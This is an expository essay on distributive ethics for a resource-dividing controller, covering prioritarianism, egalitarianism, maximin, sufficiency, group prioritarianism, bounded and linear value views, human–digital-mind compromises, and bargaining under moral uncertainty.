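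*Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests by contrast that people may value equality for its own sake if they still object to giving resources to a utility monster whose gains never diminish. Equality here means equal well-being, including length of life, because otherwise killing the poor would count as progress.

The essay rejects making equality the only aim, because a world where everyone has 10 units of well-being would then be as good as one where everyone has 100. It also rejects putting equality strictly first, because that could justify harming everyone as long as the best-off lost slightly more. It instead proposes treating total well-being and equality as two values, each mattering less relative to the other as it increases. In a very unequal world, increasing equality would then matter more than increasing well-being, and the best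 arrangement would always make the monster share.

Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that result. When there is almost no equality, a little more of it must also be worth more than what the monster loses by sharing. Even then, its victims might get very little. A commenter on the essay asks about a monster whose brain runs 10⁴⁰ humanlike processes. If each process counts as an individual, equality might favour feeding the monster.

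### The priority view

In a 1991 lecture, Derek Parfit proposed a different reason to help the badly off, the priority view: "Benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), the lecture made this view prominent among philosophers.

Parfit took his main example from Thomas Nagel, who imagined a parent of two children choosing where to live. The suburb would be better for the healthy child, but the other child has a serious condition that can be treated only in the city. In Parfit's numbers, the city gives the healthy child a well-being of 20 and the sick child 10, while the suburb gives them 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30. Nagel thought that choosing the city would be an egalitarian decision. Parfit replied that the parent could choose it without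 caring about equality, because the sick child is worse off and so that child's gain matters more.

On the priority view, the controller adds up g(w) for every recipient, where w is well-being and g is a rising, concave function. A convenient family is

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ln w when γ = 1.

The priority parameter γ sets how quickly the moral weight of extra utility falls as a person's utility rises, just as η sets how quickly marginal utility falls as a person's resources rise. At γ = 0 the view is utilitarian, and at γ = 0.5 the controller adds up the square roots of people's utilities, apart from a constant factor.

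Favouring the worse off doesn't always favour the city. The healthy child gains five times as much from the suburb as the sick child gains from the city, so the sick child's gain needs more than five times the weight for the city to be better. Adding square roots gives 8.0 for the suburb and 7.6 for the city, and logarithms also favour the suburb. The city scores higher only when γ is above about 1.9. The philosopher Michael Otsuka describes a version in which the healthy child's gain is only slightly larger than the sick child's, so a much milder priority could be enough to favour the city.

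Parfit compared being badly off to living at high altitude, where people find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. Similarly, a recipient's claim depends on their own level of well-being, so a controller can weigh it without knowing how well off others are.

The priority view can change the division between the two recipients who get √x and 2√x from a share of x. If the controller adds up the square roots of their well-being, an extra unit adds the same moral value for either recipient when the abler one has 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, times the other's share. If it adds up logarithms, the abler recipient's score is ln 2 + ½ ln x. Doubling someone's capacity then adds the same constant to their score whatever their share, so it gives the controller no reason to change the division.

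| What the controller maximises | Abler recipient's share | Well-being of the abler and less able recipients | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of well-being | 80 | 17.9 and 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Sum of the square roots of well-being | 61 | 15.7 and 6.2 | 21.9 |
| Sum of the logarithms of well-being | 50 | 14.1 and 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Well-being of the worse-off recipient | 20 | 8.9 and 8.9 | 17.9 |

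For other values of γ, the more able recipient gets 2^(2(1−γ)/(1+γ)) times as much as the other. Its share is 39 units at γ = 2 and approaches 20 units as γ rises further.

Sen's complaint that the disabled person gets a smaller share because they benefit less therefore still applies to mild versions of the priority view. With square roots, that person gets 39 units. They get more than half only when γ is above 1. Someone who thinks the disabled person should get extra help has to accept a strong priority, which will also apply in every other case.

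### Equality as an end

Egalitarians in the strict sense believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Most also care how well off people are, since otherwise equal misery would be as good as equal happiness. Parfit called this combination pluralist egalitarianism. A simple version for two recipients scores an outcome by

w₁ + w₂ − λ × (the gap between w₁ and w₂),

where λ is the importance of equality. At λ = 0.2, the abler recipient in the example gets 64 units. The two then have a well-being of 16 and 6, and the score is 22 − 2 = 20. At λ = 0.6 or more, the controller makes them equally well off, which again takes 80 units for the less able one.

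The main objection to egalitarianism concerns levelling down. Suppose two recipients have a well-being of 80 and 20, and a disaster reduces the better-off one to 20. At λ = 0.2, the score falls from 88 to 40, so the disaster is bad overall. But an egalitarian must still say that the outcome is better in one respect, because the inequality is gone, even though nobody is better off. If λ were 1.5, the score would rise from 10 to 40, and the disaster would be an improvement overall. Parfit reported that many people find it absurd to call the outcome better in even one respect. The priority view avoids the objection because it does not imply that the disaster is good in any way.

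The philosopher Larry Temkin replied that the objection relies on the false principle that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He gave the example of a woman who can conceive now and have a child whose life is barely worth living, or wait a couple of months and have a different child with a happy life. Waiting seems better, although it isn't better for either child, because only one of them will exist.

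Prioritarians can accept Temkin's point about the two children and still find levelling down worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares four people with well-being levels of 1, 1, 5 and 5 to four people with levels of 3, 7, 10 and 15. It is hard to see what is better about the first group, where the worst-off are much worse off. This argument relies on an intuition that a committed egalitarian may not share.

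Egalitarians and prioritarians may still rank outcomes identically. Every prioritarian ranking is equivalent to ranking outcomes by total well-being minus some measure of inequality, a mathematical result called the Decomposition Theorem. For example, a controller that adds up the square roots of two people's well-being considers 80 and 20 as good as 45 each. It could describe 80 and 20 as a total of 100 minus a penalty of 10 for inequality. An egalitarian could use the same formula and make the same choices for different reasons.

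The egalitarian and priority views differ if the egalitarian's ranking depends on people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the controller multiplies the lowest level of well-being by three, the middle one by two and the highest by one, then adds up the results. It can raise Able from 50 to 54 by lowering Baker from 100 to 90. If a third person, Rick, is at 70, the change raises the score from 390 to 392. If Rick is at 10, it lowers the score from 230 to 228, because Able is no longer the worst off and his gain is multiplied by two instead of three. This is true even if Rick lives on another planet or died centuries ago. Under the priority view, Rick's level doesn't affect whether the change is better.

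Temkin considers this dependence on how others fare reasonable. He imagines space travellers who could divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet. He thinks they should be willing to sacrifice more to do so if the planet's inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe, and less if they are better off. Prioritarians can reply that when other planets are poorer, the travellers should only regret that they can't send the asteroid there. The priority view has a practical advantage for a singleton with recipients scattered across space, because the singleton can use it to settle a local question without surveying everyone.

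### Maximin and sufficiency

Maximin, the rule in the table's last row, ranks outcomes only by how well off the worst-off recipient is. According to *Biases in choices about fairness*, Rawls argued for it on the grounds that people who don't know their own place in society should be extremely cautious when so much is at stake. Here the controller compares well-being directly, whereas Rawls compared goods such as income.

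Giving extra weight to the worse off can let tiny gains to one recipient outweigh enormous losses to others. Suppose 100 units are divided between two recipients. One gets √x well-being from x units, and the other gets a hundredth as much from the same amount. With equal shares, their well-being is 7.07 and 0.07. Under maximin, the inefficient recipient gets 99.99 units, which leaves both at 0.10. The efficient recipient loses 6.97 so that the other can gain 0.03. This reverses the problem of the utility monster, since nearly all the resources now go to the recipient who benefits least from them.

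Leximin, which uses the next worst-off to break ties, has the same difficulty. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a man and a group of other people all have the same chronic illness, and he is slightly worse off than they are. A pill could either stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure the whole group. Under leximin, he should get the pill, even if the group has thousands of members.

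The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between Rawls's caution and Harsanyi's averages. She argues that a person who might turn out to be anyone should give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the better ones. Her view leads to weights like the three, two and one in the example of Able and Baker, and the choice between distributions again depends partly on people it doesn't affect.

Sufficiency sets a threshold and puts people below it first. Frankfurt wanted as many people as possible to have enough, but a version based on the work of Roger Crisp also counts partial progress towards the threshold. Its controller works in two steps:

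1. Count each recipient's well-being only up to the threshold, apply a concave priority function, and make the sum as large as possible.
2. If several divisions tie, choose the one with the most total well-being above the threshold.

In the example with √x and 2√x, the division depends on the threshold. If the threshold is a well-being of 5, the less able recipient needs 25 units and the abler one gets 75. If it is 8, the less able one needs 64 and the abler one gets 36. If it is 9, the controller can't bring both recipients up to the threshold, and the abler one gets only about 20.

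Crisp set the threshold at the level above which compassion no longer applies. People feel for the poor, he argued, but they don't feel that the rich should have priority over the super-rich. But his view shares part of maximin's problem, because the smallest gain to someone just below the threshold outweighs any gains to any number of people above it.

The idea of a threshold also faces an objection from cases where everyone is above it. The philosopher Nils Holtug imagines a population in which half the people live 300 years, half live 100, and all have enough. If a drug could give everyone 200 years instead, the total would stay the same, and the sufficiency principle would give no reason to prefer either outcome. Many people would prefer the equal lifespans, which suggests that concern for the worse off doesn't stop at any particular level.

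### When everyone would prefer the gamble

The most serious utilitarian argument against the priority view concerns risk. Suppose Abel and Beth can either have a well-being of 45 each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 80 and the other 20. The toss gives each of them an expected well-being of 50. If well-being is measured so that a gamble is as good for someone as its average, the toss is better for both. But a controller that adds up the logarithms of their well-being counts 80 and 20 as only as good as 40 each, so it chooses the certain 45, which is worse for both in expectation.

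The same conflict can arise with one person. In an example from Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment, and a doctor must choose her treatment before anyone knows which.

| Treatment | Well-being if severe | Well-being if slight | Average well-being | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
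| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.29 |

The treatment for the slight impairment is better for Anandi on average, but a controller that averages the square roots would choose the other one. The choice affects nobody else, so the doctor can't be unfair to anyone. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the priority view wrongly applies a principle for conflicts between people to a single person's life.

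Prioritarians can restrict the view to such conflicts, or apply the moral weight to each person's expected well-being instead of to the outcomes. Anandi then gets the treatment that is better for her on average. But the controller would choose the coin toss for Abel and Beth, even though it knows that it will rank the result below 45 each however the coin lands.

Any rule has at least one of the two problems if it treats a transfer of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one as an improvement whenever the transfer narrows the gap without reducing the total. Egalitarians and supporters of maximin face the same choice. Utilitarians avoid it only by denying that such a transfer is an improvement. The argument is therefore persuasive only to people who find that denial easier to accept than a rule that sometimes overrides everyone's prospects.

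### Moral weight or another scale

A controller that asks people which divisions of resources they prefer can learn only the combined effect of diminishing benefits and moral weight. Suppose someone considers an 80/20 division between identical recipients as good as giving each 42.5 units. This judgment fits scoring each recipient's share x as x^0.25 and adding the scores. With the power functions used here, the combined curvature is 1 − (1 − η)(1 − γ), so different pairs of η and γ can produce the same score.

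| Curvature of benefits (η) | Priority parameter (γ) | Combined curvature | Equal share matching 80/20 if benefits were linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 45 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 42.5 |

The explanations have the same implications for the recipients in the survey, but different ones for recipients whose benefits don't diminish, such as digital minds that never get bored. The utilitarian in the top row would no longer mind an 80/20 division, while the prioritarian in the bottom row would mind it as much as before. A controller that wants to extend people's judgments to new kinds of minds therefore has to know which explanation is right.

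Asking different kinds of questions might help separate diminishing benefit from priority for the worse off. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* estimates curvature from hypothetical choices about risk, spending over time, altruism and how much more a dollar means to a poor family than to a rich one. The median estimates range from 0.6 to 13.2, with the strongest curvature for altruism. A single benefit function can't explain that range. But the extra curvature for altruism isn't necessarily priority for the worse off, because caution about risk is a separate influence that has nothing to do with how well off anyone else is.

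The philosopher John Broome raised a deeper doubt about whether the priority view differs from utilitarianism at all. Suppose a prioritarian measures well-being by w and adds up √w. A utilitarian can measure well-being by w* = √w instead and add up w*. Both theories give the abler recipient 61 units out of 100. The utilitarian would say that this recipient is only about 1.4 times as able as the other, and the prioritarian that it is twice as able but its gains matter less.

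The legal scholar Matthew Adler replies, on behalf of prioritarians, that w and w* give different sizes for the same benefits. If well-being as measured by w rises from 0 to 25 and then from 25 to 100, the second gain is three times the first on w, but the two are equal on w*. A theory of well-being should determine which scale is right before anyone asks how to divide resources, and choosing w* merely to reproduce a moral ranking rigs the measure.

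This reply works when well-being has a natural measure, such as the number of equally good years in a life. A utilitarian who says that 100 such years contain only twice as much well-being as 25 seems to have included a moral judgment in the measurement. The reply is weaker for pleasures and achievements whose sizes nobody knows how to compare, because there may be no independent fact that could show the utilitarian's scale to be wrong.

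Prioritarians could use the gamble scale to make their claim precise. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, calls this Technical Prioritarianism and distinguishes it from Primitivist Prioritarianism, which relies on a basic notion of how much well-being someone has. She argues that the intuition of priority for the worse off doesn't support the technical theory, and concludes that turning to gamble utilities is a step backwards in trying to capture that intuition.

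Under the technical theory, a gain from 25 to 100 on the gamble scale counts for less than three times as much as a gain from 0 to 25, even though it is exactly three times as good for the recipient on that scale. A prioritarian can instead say that the gamble scale is already a concave function of well-being and add up gamble utilities without further weighting. The conflict over Abel and Beth then disappears, because a coin toss between 80 and 20 may really be worse for each of them than a certain 45. But the controller's sum is then the same as in Harsanyi's theorem, which brings back the dispute over whether gamble utilities measure well-being.

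### Priority between groups

The priority view can protect a human from a super-beneficiary when the set of recipients is fixed, but it offers much less protection if the controller can replace humans. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. If the human's well-being is 1, adding up square roots gives 1 for the human and 10 × 10 = 100 for the replacements. Each replacement therefore improves the outcome, until no humans are left. Replacement also wins if outcomes are ranked by total or average well-being. It wins even under a rule that ignores well-being above the best human level, because ten good lives still count for more than one.

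Hong's alternative is to apply the concave function to whole groups. The controller adds up the well-being in each group, then maximises

g(super-beneficiaries' total) + g(humans' total).

In his example, super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from each unit of resources. Humans should then get about 0.1 per cent of the resources with a square root, half with a logarithm, and 97 per cent at γ = 2. Humans therefore get some share with any of these functions, but the size of that share depends on a parameter that the theory does not fix.

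The result also depends on how the controller draws the groups. The table applies the same formula to cases where the controller divides either humans or super-beneficiaries into ten groups.

| Priority parameter (γ) | One group of each | Humans in ten groups | Super-beneficiaries in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 2 | 97% | 99.7% | 76% |

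*Share of resources going to humans*

Hong recognises that it matters how individuals are grouped. If each individual is a separate group, his theory becomes the ordinary priority view, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it becomes something like utilitarianism. He suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain vast differences in well-being, such as humans and super-beneficiaries, but not groups based on the number of hairs on someone's head.

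That test separates humans from super-beneficiaries, but it may also separate digital minds from each other. If fast digital minds had 1,000 times as much well-being as slow ones, speed would explain a vast difference, and the slow minds would have a claim to a group of their own. With a logarithm, humans' share would then fall from a half to a third. Hong also says the test isn't a necessary condition, since people often treat minorities that are no worse off than others as distinct groups.

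He argues that any theory of groups depends on judgments about who should get what. He compares this with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, in which philosophers decide which possible worlds are most similar to ours partly by asking which claims about what would have happened are true. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but if the controller treats humanity as one group because it already believes that humans deserve a share, the formula can't supply an independent reason for that belief.

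A further difficulty arises when the controller can create new groups. Suppose a single group has a total well-being of 1,000, and the controller splits it into bald and non-bald people by slightly oppressing the bald. If the score is the sum of the square roots of each group's well-being, it rises from about 32 to nearly 45, although nobody is better off. Hong avoids this result by claiming that outcomes with different groups are incomparable, so neither is better than the other. He accepts the awkward consequence that creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either.

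This rule implies that the controller has no reason to create super-beneficiaries, which is useful for humans. Once super-beneficiaries exist, however, a future with both groups can be compared with one in which humans die out, because both groups appear in each history. Under Hong's theory, extinction is then worse. Strict person-affecting views, by contrast, do not imply that it is worse to replace one generation of humans with super-beneficiaries than with another generation of humans.

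Hong also counts past well-being. He accepts that whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or a non-Egyptian could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and he regards this as an advantage because it can support reparations for old injustices. But counting the past could put humans at a disadvantage when the first super-beneficiaries appear. Humanity would have thousands of years of accumulated well-being and the newcomers none, so the newcomers would have priority until their total caught up.

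Hong's theory can disadvantage large groups in another way. He imagines a few extremely well-off royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If the masses have more total well-being than the royals, his theory may favour adding one royal with a mediocre life over doubling the well-being of everyone else. For example, suppose ten royals have 1,000 units of well-being each and two million other people have one unit each. At γ = 2, adding a royal with 50 units improves the outcome about twice as much as doubling the well-being of all two million.

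With a logarithm or a square root, doubling the masses' well-being is better no matter how many of them there are. The logarithmic version therefore avoids this objection and still gives humans half in the two-group case. But that half goes to humanity as a group. If the controller measures the group by its total well-being, it could give most of the half to a few unusually efficient humans, and a person who benefits little from resources would again get a small share.

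## Dividing resources between rival views of what is valuable

People can agree on how much each recipient gains from any given share and still disagree about which outcome is best. Some might want to fill distant galaxies with happy lives, while others want to leave them untouched. A controller may be unsure who is right, or it may consist of factions that disagree, as a world republic would. It then has to divide its resources between uses. How it should do so depends on the value function of the whole, which shows how much better an outcome becomes as more resources go to what a given view counts as good.

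The stock of resources could be very large. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, estimates in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that roughly 10²² star systems are within humanity's reach.

### Linear and bounded views

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern measured a person's utility. Extinction scores 0 and the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two.

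On a linear view, value is proportional to the resources that go to the best use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill test such views on a future they call Common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at any time live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. A linear view implies that a 0.001 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of this utopia. The same holds for any chance much above one in 10²².

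Many people find that absurd, and a bounded view avoids it by putting a ceiling on value. In the version Forethought discusses, the controller adds up everyone's well-being and applies a function that rises towards a fixed limit. For example, if x star systems are in good use, the value might be x/(x + 1). One star system then gives half of the maximum value, and nine give 90 per cent. Supporters of this view can therefore get close to the maximum with a tiny share of the stock, while supporters of a linear view need almost all of it to do the same.

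A concave function can also rise without limit, as the logarithm does. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views with such functions because they find these views less plausible than bounded ones and harder to satisfy.

### When a ceiling makes no difference

The ceiling might apply to the value of the entire universe or only to the value humanity adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the universal version more natural, but argue that it is nearly linear in practice. The universe is much larger than the part we can observe and probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity can therefore change the total value only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range.

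Suppose that the value of the universe is T/(T + 100), where T is the total amount of good in it, measured in the controller's units. If there is nothing good elsewhere, the controller's first 50 units add 0.33 and the next 50 add 0.17, or half as much. If there are 100 million units of good elsewhere, the second 50 add only about one part in a million less than the first 50.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that many other views, including average utilitarianism, also become additive when there is a large enough population that our choices don't affect. If N people have an average well-being of a, adding someone with a well-being of w changes the average by (w − a)/(N + 1). When N is enormous, adding another such person changes it by almost the same amount again. Maximising the average therefore amounts to maximising the sum of w − a over all the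 people added.

But the argument for near-linearity doesn't work for every bounded function. If the value of the universe is 1 − e^(−T/100), the second 50 units add 61 per cent as much value as the first 50, however much good there is elsewhere, because a larger background reduces both gains by the same factor. The hyperbolic tangent, which Forethought mentions as an example of a bounded function, flattens in the same way. For functions like these, the view is nearly linear only if the ceiling is so high that humanity's whole contribution covers a small part of the curve.

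Supporters of a ceiling can also apply it only to the difference that humanity makes. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such views violate stochastic dominance, because they can favour one gamble over another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness.

### Goods, bads and low bounds

A bounded view also needs a rule for combining happiness with suffering. It can subtract bads from goods and then apply the curve to the result (a joint count), or apply the curve to goods and bads separately and then subtract (a separate count).

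Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and no bad. With x/(x + 2) as the curve, the first future ranks higher if the curve is applied to good minus bad (0.82 against 0.71), but the second ranks higher if the curve is applied to good and bad separately before subtracting (0.71 against 0.50).

| Future | Joint count | Separate count |
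|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.71 | 0.71 |

They think counting goods and bads separately is more natural, but it is extremely demanding if the ceiling is low. Suppose one good star system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and bads count as heavily as goods. If a civilisation fills 10²² star systems and just one is full of misery, the civilisation's total value can't exceed half the ceiling.

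The joint count is much more forgiving, but tiny changes can change the score greatly. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness, the total is zero. Adding one more happy star system would raise the score to a half, the same as if there had been no misery.

Setting a lower limit on how bad things can get also creates a problem. Forethought imagines a future in which the solar system is full of beings in excruciating pain. A new technology would either make this hell ten times as large or end it painlessly. If a hell with ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. But if the original hell is already close to the lower limit, enlarging it makes things only slightly worse, so a small chance of ending it would justify the risk.

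This is a strong reason to reject a floor, but if there is a low ceiling and no floor, even a tiny chance of the worst future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. That future would use all 10²² star systems to produce suffering, and it could be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the ceiling is above it. Linear views also have absurd implications, so a controller has good reason not to rely entirely on either kind of view.

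### All, nothing or 0.01 per cent

Shulman and Bostrom offer a compromise for a world that contains both humans and super-beneficiaries. They compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get everything.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get everything.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to digital minds that benefit far more from resources than humans do, and C gives 99.99 per cent to those digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human perspective C may also be "90+%" as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world astronomically wealthy. If there were 10²² star systems to divide, the human share under C would give each of eight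 billion people about 125 million of them.

But wealth alone doesn't justify that figure. If value to humans were linear in resources, C would be worth only 0.01 per cent of A, however large the stock was. Suppose instead that value to humans is logarithmic in resources, and that the whole stock is 10^N times the amount at which this value is zero. A then scores N. Under C, humans have 10^(N−4) times that amount, so C scores N − 4. C is therefore (N − 4)/N as good as A, which reaches 90 per cent only when N is 40.

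N depends on where the zero point is. If humanity needs a whole star system to reach zero, N is 22 and C is 82 per cent as good as A. But humanity lives on much less. Eight billion human bodies together use about 10¹² watts, while 10²² stars, most of them dimmer than the Sun, might produce roughly 10⁴⁸ watts. If bare subsistence is the zero point, N is about 36 and C is 89 per cent as good as A.

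The logarithm therefore falls just short of the claim. Other curvatures give very different results.

| Curvature of value to humans (η) | C as a percentage of A, N = 22 | C as a percentage of A, N = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 39 | 40 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 82 | 89 |
| 1.26 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

With a curvature of 1.26, the estimate from the happiness surveys, value to humans levels off and they lose almost nothing under C. However, the surveys cover only ordinary incomes, and the smallest survey is consistent with a curvature of 0.9. People might also want things they can never get enough of. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) mentions people who would value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want ever more copies of themselves, or collect galaxies for their own sake.

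A slightly more generous compromise, in which humans get 1 per cent of the stock, is much safer for them, and the total utilitarian loses only 1 per cent. The logarithmic score is then (N − 2)/N, or 91 per cent of A when N is 22. At a curvature of 0.9, raising the human share from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent increases its value from about 40 to 63 per cent of A. Humans would then prefer the compromise to an even chance of getting everything or nothing, whereas with 0.01 per cent they would prefer the gamble.

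Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement would be harder to keep than to describe. Super-beneficiaries could still gain more than humans from the last 0.01 per cent, and might greatly outnumber humans. One suggestion is to create a supermajority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. This could make it stable, but it raises the question of whether it is acceptable to engineer minds to consent. Shulman and Bostrom compare protecting humans to the common practice of protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as elderly and disabled people.

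### Two linear views

Small concessions are much less useful when both sides have linear views. Suppose that one faction, the settlers, wants to fill every galaxy with happy lives, and another, the conservers, wants to leave every galaxy untouched. The controller is 60 per cent confident that the settlers are right and 40 per cent confident that the conservers are. If the settlers get x of the 100 units and each view scores one point per unit, the weighted sum is

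0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x.

Expected value is greatest when the settlers get everything. They would still get everything if the controller were only 51 per cent confident in their view, but nothing if it were 49 per cent confident.

The Nash bargaining rule instead maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If neither side gets anything without an agreement, the product is x(100 − x), which is largest when each side gets half. The controller can account for its confidence in each view by maximising x^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4, which gives the settlers 60 units and the conservers 40.

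As with recipients, the result depends on what each side would have without an agreement, which *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls the disagreement point. If the alternative is a lottery that gives the settlers a 60 per cent chance of getting everything, they can already expect 60 units. Neither side could gain without the other losing, so the only acceptable division would be 60/40.

Even the choice of bargaining rule is open to dispute. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists several plausible axioms, but they don't determine a unique solution, and choosing between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules requires a further axiom. Both rules give each faction half when nobody gets anything without an agreement. The weighted sum needs no disagreement point, but *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that maximising a sum of utilities can leave a party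 worse off than it would be without an agreement.

Bargaining also limits the influence of unlikely views on which the stakes are enormous. Suppose the controller has 1 per cent confidence in a view on which every unit matters a thousand times as much as on its rival. Each unit given to this view adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the weighted sum, while a unit given to the rival adds 0.99, so maximizing the sum gives the unlikely view everything. Under the Nash rule, multiplying one view's values by a constant doesn't change the division, so the factor of a thousand has no effect. With the controller's confidence as weights, the unlikely view gets one unit in every hundred.

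This is an advantage if the large stakes come from an arbitrary choice of scale, but a disadvantage if they are real. Greaves and the philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt compared bargaining with maximising the weighted sum in a 2019 version of *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They found bargaining somewhat less prone to letting unlikely views take over, but tentatively preferred the weighted sum. In the published version, they found that a weighted sum with a suitable normalisation has many of bargaining's advantages, and left open which approach is better.

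A decision-maker could also give each view its own budget. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a proposal that a donor torn between global health and the long-term future give 60 per cent of her donations to global health. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines an agent for each moral theory, who gets resources in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in that theory and can then bargain with the other agents.

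Splitting the stock 60/40 between the settlers and conservers has an expected score of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, compared with 60 if the settlers get everything. The split guarantees that at least 40 units will go to the right use, but a controller that cares only about the expected score has no reason to choose it. Choosing the split requires some other reason, such as fairness to the factions or a special aversion to getting everything wrong.

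### How the common scale changes the verdict

The settlers and conservers each scored one point per unit, but neither view implies that a point on one scale is worth the same as a point on the other. The same problem arises with a linear view and a bounded one. Suppose the controller is equally confident in both, has 10²² star systems to divide, and scores the bounded view as y/(y + 1) when it gets y systems. The bounded view's share then depends on what the controller assumes the two views have in common.

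| What both views agree on | Star systems for the bounded view | Fraction of its maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| The value of one star system in good use | 0.4 | 29% |
| The difference between extinction and the best future | 100 billion | nearly 100% |
| The spread of values, if every amount from 0 to 10²² is equally likely | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | nearly 100% |

The last row uses variance normalisation. In every row, the linear view gets more than 99.999 per cent of the stock, so its supporters have little reason to care which scale the controller chooses. Supporters of the bounded view could get a whole galaxy's worth of stars or less than half a star system, depending on that choice.

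The scale matters more to both sides when the controller chooses between gambles, because it can't always give each side what it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three views, held with equal confidence. One has no ceiling or floor on value, another has both, and the third has only a ceiling. On every view, extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 1. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the others. The worst future scores −10,000 on the view with only a ceiling and −1 on the other two.

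The controller has two options. The safe option gives a 90 per cent chance of Common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. The table shows each option's average score under four ways of putting the views on a common scale. Scores are comparable only within a row.

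| What the controller makes equal | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Best future minus extinction | 0.53 | −333 |
| Extinction minus worst future | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Best future minus worst future | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Values on which pairs of views seem to agree | 167 | 1,667 |

The last row follows a suggestion by Moorhouse and MacAskill. The unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so the controller gives the worst future the same score on both. The two views with ceilings seem to agree about how good the best future is, so the controller matches their scores for that future. This matching multiplies the unbounded view's scores by 10,000, so its preference for the ambitious option determines the result.

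Moorhouse and MacAskill object to the rules in the first three rows because they depend on how large the accessible universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under these rules, someone who learned this and was choosing between options on a familiar scale should have cut the weight they gave the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was. That seems the wrong response to learning that more is at stake on that view.

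They find variance normalisation more plausible. With their assumptions, the two options come out close together, and the safe one is slightly better. They also think variance normalisation gives the unbounded view more influence over attempts to reach the best futures, but this depends on which futures the controller considers likely. In the division of star systems, where every amount was equally likely, it gave the bounded view a larger share than the other rules did.

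### What trade adds

After resources are divided, factions with different values may trade their shares. In an example from Forethought, one group wants a common-sense utopia and another wants as much total well-being as possible. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also gain from trade if they differ in which places they care about, how soon they want resources, or how much risk they will accept.

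Sometimes the same resources can serve two views. Suppose one faction values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each controls 50 units of resources. If they pool their resources to create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise, each unit might produce 80 per cent as much bliss as a unit devoted to bliss alone, and 80 per cent as much wisdom as a unit devoted to wisdom alone. Each faction would then get the equivalent of 80 units instead of 50. The shared project is worthwhile for both as long as it gives each faction more than half of what it could get by using all 100 units in its own way.

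This is less likely to work between linear views. If the best use of resources is very specific on each view, a mixture may be almost worthless on both. Forethought points out that people with similar views can gain less from trade than people with very different ones. Two people who want to worship different gods have little to offer each other if no one can worship both, but either might reach a good bargain with an environmentalist.

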